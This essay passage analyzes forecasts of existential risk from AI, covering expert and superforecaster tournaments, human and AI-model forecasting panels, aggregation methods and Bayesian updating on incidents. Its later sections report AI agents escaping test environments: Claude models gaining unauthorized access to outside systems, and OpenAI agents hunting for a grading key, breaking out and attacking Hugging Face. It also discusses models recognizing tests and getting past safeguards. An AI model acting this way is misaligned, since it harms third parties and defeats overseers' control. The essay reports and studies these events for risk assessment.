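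Discussion changed the forecasts surprisingly little, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither group materially changed the other's views. In the private first stage, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doesn't put much weight on even this change, because news about AI safety could have caused some of it and more experts than superforecasters dropped out.

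Results from the tournament's short-term questions so far don't show which group deserves more trust. The two groups did about equally well overall on 38 short-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### Twenty-two people and the search for cruxes

Some readers of these results suspected that the two sides hadn't really engaged with each other. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with the adversarial collaboration whose final medians were 20% and 0.12%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 skeptics who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the 11 concerned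 participants.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, turned 33 of them into quick forecasting questions, and studied four in depth.

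At the start, the medians were 25% for the concerned group and 0.10% for the skeptics, so the gap shrank by about five percentage points. Most of that change probably didn't come from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously, which was news they would have seen anyway.

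The most useful question for narrowing the disagreement between skeptical and concerned participants was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant were 22.7 percentage points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce this gap to about 21.5 points, or by roughly 5%.

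Part of the reason is that the answer to a question can change both sides' estimates without bringing them closer together. The skeptics gave this finding about a 1% chance and would have raised their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. Suppose a concerned participant starts at 20%, gives the finding a one-in-three chance, and would move to 40% if it happened and 10% if it didn't. The gap between the two sides would then grow from about 20 points to 39 if the finding happened, and shrink to about 10 if it didn't. The skeptic expects the gap to halve by 2030 because the concerned participant will probably see no such finding and lower their estimate. The concerned participant expects the gap to stay close to 20 points on average.

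The two sides also cared about different questions. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were mostly about alignment research, but also included a major war between superpowers. The skeptics' strongest cruxes were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects, though often debated, were a weak crux, as was progress on many specific capabilities.

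The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. But they disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

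The groups' forecasts were much closer on a question about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, to at least one of several bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population through misalignment, or very low human well-being. Karger takes this to mean that much of the disagreement is about timing. That's plausible, but this question also covered more outcomes than the original one, which could explain some of the agreement.

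Rosenberg and colleagues also think the groups started from different assumptions about the world. The skeptics expected it to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group had in mind the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary replied that the difference over theoretical arguments may come from the debate itself, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen. Another reader noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned position left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right. Soares's argument depends on that claim, so the two sides may have understood each other less well than one would expect from the hours they spent in discussion.

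### Choosing the median or the mean

The average of the 22 final forecasts also differs greatly depending on whether it is a mean or a median. The mean is about 12%, while the median is 2.2%, halfway between the highest forecast from a skeptic (2%) and the lowest from a concerned participant (2.4%). The median would have been higher if the organizers had recruited more concerned people.

The median and the mean of a group's forecasts can move in opposite directions. During the project, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The mean depended heavily on a few people, since one forecast of 3% accounted for half of the initial mean.

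The usual argument for the median is that careless answers have little effect on it, and one skeptic's first forecast did contain a typo. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy on short-term questions by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But the median would be the same whether the most worried person said 3% or 90%. Readers should use the mean if they think each forecaster is equally likely to have the right probability, for the same reason that Bates should have averaged the risk across his possible worlds, and the median if they think the extreme answers are mostly mistakes. Organizers can let readers choose by publishing the full distribution of answers.

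### The human panel and the AI panel in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth survey wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 was 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt a response before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

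Superforecasters sometimes gave higher risk estimates than experts. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035.

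In September 2026 the institute added a panel of AI models, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). According to *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The forecasts run weekly, according to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Each model does its own web research and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

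These are the two panels' forecasts without any condition on AI progress:

| Global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Caused by AI, AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| From any cause, LEAP experts | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| From any cause, AIRO | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The AI models put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 about three times as high as the LEAP experts did. The four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6% and a mean of 5.25%. Given that median and maximum, the middle two forecasts must both be at least 4.5%, so Opus 5 is the outlier.

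AIRO's long-term figures are very close to the 5% and 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. The LEAP experts' figures are less than half as high. The two expert groups contained different people and answered differently worded questions, so the lower figures may not mean that experts have become less worried.

AIRO put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe in the next 12 months at 0.01%. Christiano's estimate of AI takeover within a year is nearer 10% than 1%, which is up to a thousand times higher. The two estimates can differ without contradiction because a takeover might leave most people alive, and AIRO forecasts human disempowerment separately. But this explains a thousandfold gap only if takeovers almost never kill a tenth of humanity, and Christiano has said that most people could die.

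### What AIRO's conditional forecasts mean

AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI improved faster or slower than expected. On September 10, the models' median forecast for the top score on the capabilities index six months later was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. The same factor would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The LEAP experts' estimates for 2030 were more than twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, but those scenarios are much further apart than a median score and a 75th-percentile score.

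As Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, conditional forecasts don't establish cause and effect. A high score next March, for example, could reflect intense competition between developers, which might be dangerous for other reasons. The factor of 1.42 therefore doesn't measure how much safety a government would gain by holding scores down. The arrows in MTAIR don't establish cause and effect either.

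The models may also be worse at this kind of question. People at the institute told Alexander that, about a year earlier, AI forecasters had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters. To study questions of cause and effect, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

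The institute describes automated forecasting as a supplement to human forecasts, and AIRO's forecasts under different policies as preliminary. It also warns that AIRO's figures for smaller AI incidents cover economic damage as well as deaths, since either can meet the threshold. It trusts the models mainly because one matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But a benchmark can score only questions that have resolved, so it hasn't tested forecasts of whether a tenth of humanity will die in 2050.

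### Why medians from separate questions may not fit together

One person's probabilities should obey the rules for combining them, but a group's medians don't have to. Suppose three forecasters each give a chance that AGI arrives and a chance of catastrophe if it does:

| | AGI arrives | Catastrophe, if it does | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Second forecaster | 20% | 10% | 2% |
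| Third forecaster | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 2% |

All three are consistent, but the median overall risk is 2%, while the product of the other two medians is 5%. The medians come from different people, so no single person has to believe all of them.

Hadshar reports that 78 superforecasters answered a follow-up survey after the 2022 tournament. Their median probability for extinction caused by AI by 2100 had been 0.225%, and their median for extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, was 1%. If one person held both views and meant the same thing by extinction each time, they could give AGI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070, since 22.5% × 1% = 0.225%. But these medians don't show that superforecasters thought AGI was unlikely, because the two medians may not match any one person's views. The two questions also described extinction differently, and only one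 specified AI as the cause.

The LEAP forecasts raise a similar puzzle. The chance of rapid progress by 2030 should be the same whether it is inferred from the forecasts for 2030, 2050 or 2100. But if slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the experts' overall medians would imply a 24% chance from the 2030 forecasts, 25% from the 2050 forecasts and 37.5% from the 2100 forecasts. Scenarios between slow and rapid progress could explain the difference, and so could the use of medians.

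A forecast of total risk can also differ from the sum of the forecasts for each cause. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, but their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters other than disease add up to about 0.47%. They may have attributed the rest to other causes, or the gap may come from adding medians.

The remedy is to calculate each person's result first and then take the median. The institute did this for the share of global catastrophic risk that experts attribute to AI, and got 67% for rapid progress. This method keeps each person's answers together, but it can't correct answers that were already inconsistent.

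### Agreement between forecasters who share sources

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The question did not specify a time frame. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

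The models' agreement on 10% is weaker evidence than 241 independent estimates would be. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Models released since March 2026 agree even more closely than earlier ones, which could mean that they understand the risk better or that their training data overlap more.

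A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. If *N* forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If the errors of any two models had a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, averaging 241 models would be about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. Adding thousands more would never make the average more accurate than that, because averaging can't remove an error that all the models share.

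AIRO's models do their own research, which may reduce the overlap, but they can all find the same published forecasts. The rule of one model per family is also weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI made two of the four models and Anthropic made the other two. At a correlation of 0.5, the panel is equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters. Opus 5's disagreement suggests that the four models aren't just repeating one number.

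Human forecasters also share sources. If ten experts rely on Toby Ord's book, their forecasts repeat Ord's view ten times. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Following peers can be sensible if they have learned something new, but if everyone is waiting for everyone else, one influential person could move the whole group.

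Study participants usually give their most independent answers before they talk to anyone. Karger now prefers surveys to long debates, partly because busy experts drop out and partly because discussion changed few minds. For AI models, Kauk suggests withholding published risk estimates from the training data and seeing whether the models still give similar figures.

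## Testing whether an estimate deserves trust

The AI models Kauk surveyed mostly gave figures near 10%, but agreement doesn't make a forecast accurate. People usually trust a forecast because they can check the reasoning behind it or because the forecaster has been right before. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that estimates of extinction from AI fail both tests.

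### The argument that nobody can justify the numbers

One way to justify a probability is to count similar cases. Insurers do this with past accidents among similar drivers, a group called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgment. In 2015, for example, a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that there are too few for a good trend line, and that any trend would describe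 current AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroids. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls as energy rises and extend the pattern to impacts nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests then help them estimate how much energy would darken the sky long enough to ruin world agriculture. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers have estimated the computing power AGI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain's, but this assumption is much shakier than the ones used for asteroids, and the resulting estimate has no bearing on whether people would keep control.

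That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. A good track record might be a reason to trust one group's estimate without an explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasting skill carries over to such an unusual question. For example, an excellent record on elections would not justify preparing for aliens if the same forecaster predicted they would land within a year.

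They also argue that no realistic track record would be long enough to show that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, this affects only one question in a hundred. They calculate that the better forecaster would need about 100 million questions to score better reliably under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

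These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. Asking only about rare events reduces the number further. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and those estimates are correct, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens. So if none does, the estimates were probably too high. The more serious difficulty is that we might learn very little about a person's judgment of AI from their answers to 300 questions about earthquakes and coups.

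### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how evidence should change degrees of belief. On this view, a probability doesn't need a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that, but they object to basing policy on such estimates. They argue that a government that restricts what people can do owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't enough.

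A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a stronger objection, that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they could know this. They argue that whoever wants to limit freedom bears the burden of proof, so they set aside ways that forecasts might be too low. That may be a good rule for a government, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

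Their best reason for thinking that estimates are too high is selection. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Their weaker reason is that the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. But someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%, which is also the right figure to bet on, as with Bates's possible worlds.

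In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) takes a position between the two sides. He agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI, but thinks expert judgment may be the best evidence available. He wants policymakers to ask experts for more than a probability.

### The record on AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor were more hopeful about forecasting AI milestones, such as test scores, because these aren't unique or rare events. Many such forecasts can now be checked, and most were too low.

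In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise proves little, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. The result still favors the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 3.7, the ratio of their probabilities. But although the experts did better on AI progress, the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's short-term questions.

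Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, scored a wider set of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated progress, and they did so slightly. Someone who read their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have forecast well.

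| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
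| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters on the first two tests, but his predictions were still far too low. He attributes his early errors largely to not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, which often led him to predict something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who got the trend wrong would miss most of the rows in the table, so it contains fewer independent failures than rows. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

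The misses still matter for p(doom). The LEAP experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 (5% with rapid progress, 1% with slow progress and 2% overall) fit a 25% chance of rapid progress, if we ignore scenarios in between. Someone who raised that chance to 75% because of the record would double their overall estimate to 4%. The record gives no reason to change the 5% or the 1%, which depend on what AI does once it is capable.

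### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

AI systems now forecast as well as the best people on ordinary questions. Alexander points to their results on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition. Most of the top performers are specialized systems from startups, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. If skill at forecasting elections and prices extends to existential risk, anyone can now get an expert-level p(doom) for very little money.

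Skill at ordinary forecasting may partly carry over to forecasts of catastrophe. Good forecasters look for comparable cases, notice when an outcome requires several things to happen, and change their minds by about the right amount when they see new evidence. These habits should help with almost any question. A forecast of catastrophe also consists partly of ordinary forecasts, such as how fast AI will improve and whether governments will regulate it, and those can eventually be checked against what happened.

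Against this, forecasters learned these habits on questions with answers. Someone who is overconfident about elections finds out within a few years, while someone who is overconfident about human extinction never gets that correction. And three of the question types that Alexander lists as unproven for AI forecasters are ones that any estimate of AGI risk depends on:

- Conditional questions, such as how likely a takeover is if AGI arrives, were a clear weakness of AI forecasters a year ago.
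- Causal questions ask what difference an action would make. An AI forecaster might answer one by working through every combination of the other relevant factors, which would exhaust a human expert but cost an AI forecaster only some extra computing. At least one company tries something like this, but no study has shown how well it works.
- Questions about AI progress have defeated people and AI systems alike. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. It did so in September.

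The failures on AI progress are the most worrying, because they happened on short-run questions with clear answers, where forecasting skill should have helped most. They weaken the argument that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction deserve extra trust because of their record in other fields. Those estimates could still be correct, since a person can misjudge how fast AI improves and be right that people will contain it. But a forecaster's record on short-run questions is most useful when those questions are connected to the long-run one, and most popular questions about AI have very little connection to it.

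### Finding questions that would change an estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find better questions using conditional trees, which are simplified Bayesian networks of forecasting questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. The interviewers first asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for events that would greatly change that probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given that an earlier event had happened.

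The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to score. Eight other forecasters, whom the study calls superforecasters, estimated the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if that event did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of extinction risk.

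A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this differs from asking which event would be most shocking. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 2%. One event would raise that to 20% but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, so the expected size of the change is about 0.04 percentage points. Another has a 40% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 3.5%, while its absence would lower the risk to 1%. The expected size of that change is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2 points, about thirty times as much.

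McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two popular websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten website questions. The table shows each score as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Origin | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or freedom of movement | interviews | 3.55% |
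| Revenue from deep learning | interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI | interviews | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | interviews | 1.37% |
| Success of a "superalignment" research effort | website | 0.28% |
| A long-running bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test | website | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. If the two sources were equally good, a gap this large would appear about one time in 40 (*p* = .025). For questions with later deadlines, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

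The ninefold result depends on eight people making quick forecasts about unlikely, distant events. The comparison also slightly favors the new method, because the websites choose questions that interest their users and weren't trying to predict extinction. The scores measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether they really do update as predicted. The ranking is still useful. Several of the popular questions are about whether machines will match people, but the eight forecasters expected to learn more from whether AI had actually hurt anyone.

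### Updating on one piece of evidence

People can use evidence from current systems now rather than waiting until 2030. This evidence rarely bears directly on extinction, so people should use it to update the estimate for a particular step in a risk map, which then changes the total.

Someone might give a 10% chance to the hypothesis that AI systems will seek power against their developers' wishes once they are much more capable. The odds in its favor are then 1 to 9. Suppose an incident happens that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds double to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 9), or about 18%.

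Counting possible worlds gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 worlds, the hypothesis is true in 100 and false in 900. If the incident happens in 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, it happens in 60 + 270 = 330 worlds, and the hypothesis is true in 60 of them, or 18%. The incident doesn't happen in the other 670, and the hypothesis is true in 40 of those, or 6%. Someone who would raise their estimate from 10% to 18% after an incident therefore has to lower it to 6% if the same period passes without one. Many people who write about AI risk seem willing to make only one of these two adjustments.

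The 18% covers only part of the pathway to catastrophe, so it isn't the new p(doom). If the remaining steps have a combined probability of 20%, the risk on this pathway rises from 2% to about 3.6%, assuming the incident doesn't change the estimates for those steps.

Related incidents usually provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 9, or 10%, and doubled them for each case would reach 16 to 9, or 64%. But all four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, and a configuration mistake then connected it to the open internet. Once the first case is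 known, the other three are much less surprising whether or not the hypothesis is true, so they should change the odds much less.

An estimate of how often a model misbehaves also depends on how many opportunities it had. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case as severe as these four. The behavior therefore looks rare, but an earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth case, and most of the transcripts probably gave the model no reason to break into anything.

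### The Hugging Face incident

In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models instead hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate damage was limited. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to the police before anyone there knew where it had come from. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

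Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, add that hundreds of agents took part and were trying to find out how the test would be graded. They write that AI safety researchers have mostly seen the incident as a failure of alignment, a problem those researchers expect to get worse as agents learn to conceal their reasoning, while cybersecurity practitioners have mostly seen a company that neglected basic precautions.

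The two camps accept roughly the same facts but disagree about how surprising those facts would be if the models weren't dangerous. In the earlier example, both might say that a poorly secured test had a 60% chance of ending like this if later models will seek power. A safety researcher might put the chance at 30% if they won't, reasoning that a model with acceptable goals would usually stay within the test. That researcher's estimate that later models will seek power rises from 10% to 18%. A security practitioner might say 60% in that case too, because any capable agent that is told to hack things and left with a way out will probably find it. The evidence is then equally likely either way, so the practitioner's estimate stays at 10%.

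Commentators fall at different points on this scale. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, counts the attack among increasingly concerning incidents and expects much worse to come. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thinks the early reactions were overblown, because the agents weren't properly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company moved from one reading toward the other, first treating the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluding that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

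The wording used to describe an incident can lead readers to assume how likely it was under each hypothesis without thinking it through. *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) objects to a viral summary in which Patel wrote of "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Marcus quotes, agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things but called the summary's language misleading. Calling the incident a secret civilization implies that it was more likely if AI systems seek power, whereas saying that "hundreds of agents searched for a grading key and broke into a company's servers" leaves open whether it was.

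Researchers could narrow the disagreement by putting models with different training into the same badly secured test, cut off from any real company. If nearly all of them broke out, that would support the security explanation, and if only some did, training would look more important. The instructions would have to be realistic, since a model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a target without being willing to harm a real one. This is one reason the four Claude incidents are weaker evidence about goals, but Anthropic may have overstated the point. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a letter, which the company later walked back, telling Congress that misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did.

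Someone who accepts the security reading may still have reason to revise p(doom). Kapoor and Narayanan favor that reading, yet they write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. On a risk map, weaker precautions raise the probability that containment fails. If someone raises that probability from 20% to 30% and changes nothing else, the risk on any pathway that requires a containment failure goes up by half.

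They also find some reassurance in the incident. It came to light while rogue agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, which fits their view that dangers will appear gradually. The incident is evidence against scenarios in which AI systems show no sign of misalignment until they are strong enough to take over, but it is weaker evidence about the next generation of models, because the agents people catch are the clumsy ones.

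### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models from very low to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with a series of claims, which fall into three broad groups:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly.
- Severe misalignment that shows up across many situations, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
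- If models are misaligned in less pervasive ways, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

The same document lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models might have more covert ability than Anthropic believes, or might recognize tests more often and behave better in them.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

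So METR and Anthropic agree on the rating while disagreeing about the reasons, and this matters for forecasts about later models. Some invented numbers show how much. Let catastrophe require a model that is capable enough, misaligned and able to get past the safeguards:

| | Capable enough | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once models are capable enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the alignment evidence | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
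| Trusts only the limits on ability | 2% | 50% | 50% | 0.5% | 25% |

The two observers give the same figure today but would differ tenfold about a stronger model. Limited ability also becomes a weaker reason for reassurance as AI improves. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had relied partly on limited ability in accepting that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk.

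How much METR's agreement should reassure anyone else depends on how likely METR was to agree even if the risk was high. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. If such a review would find low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high, a reader who starts at a 10% chance of high risk should lower that only to about 7%. An investigation that would almost certainly have caught a problem would justify a much bigger drop.

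More access doesn't always make the evidence easier to interpret. METR's next project, on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, drew on extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative because it might help other developers, so outsiders have to take METR's likelihoods on trust.

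### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Even a long run of safe years may be weak evidence of whether a warning was right, because people act on warnings. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses an asteroid to illustrate the problem. If astronomers found one on course for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it. If they were certain to succeed, the probability of extinction would be about zero, but they would still need to deflect the asteroid.

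With asteroids, a forecaster can avoid this by leaving human action out of the estimate. That can't work for AI, which wouldn't exist without human action. The commenter adds that leaving out only safety work doesn't give a natural baseline either, because developers try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them, and concludes that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless. That conclusion is too strong, because forecasters can give separate figures with and without new precautions, as the Delphi experts did. The precautions do need to be described clearly so that people can tell later which forecast applies.

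Without such conditions, survival is easy to misread. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk over a decade at 20% if companies take no new precautions, and another puts it at 1%. If companies take none and the decade passes safely, the evidence favors the second forecaster by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.24. If the first forecaster's warning leads to precautions that remove four-fifths of the risk, the two figures fall to 4% and 0.2%, and survival favors the second forecaster by a factor of only about 1.04. Survival would then barely help distinguish a disaster that the warning prevented from a risk that was small all along.

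Warnings about AI may already be helping to prevent the incidents they predict. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public reaction to the incidents of 2026 as fierce, even though the harm was small, and credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies. If companies improve their security as a result, fewer incidents will occur, and people who predicted more will seem to have exaggerated. Warnings can also increase the danger they describe, for example by convincing a government that AI is powerful enough to be worth racing to build.

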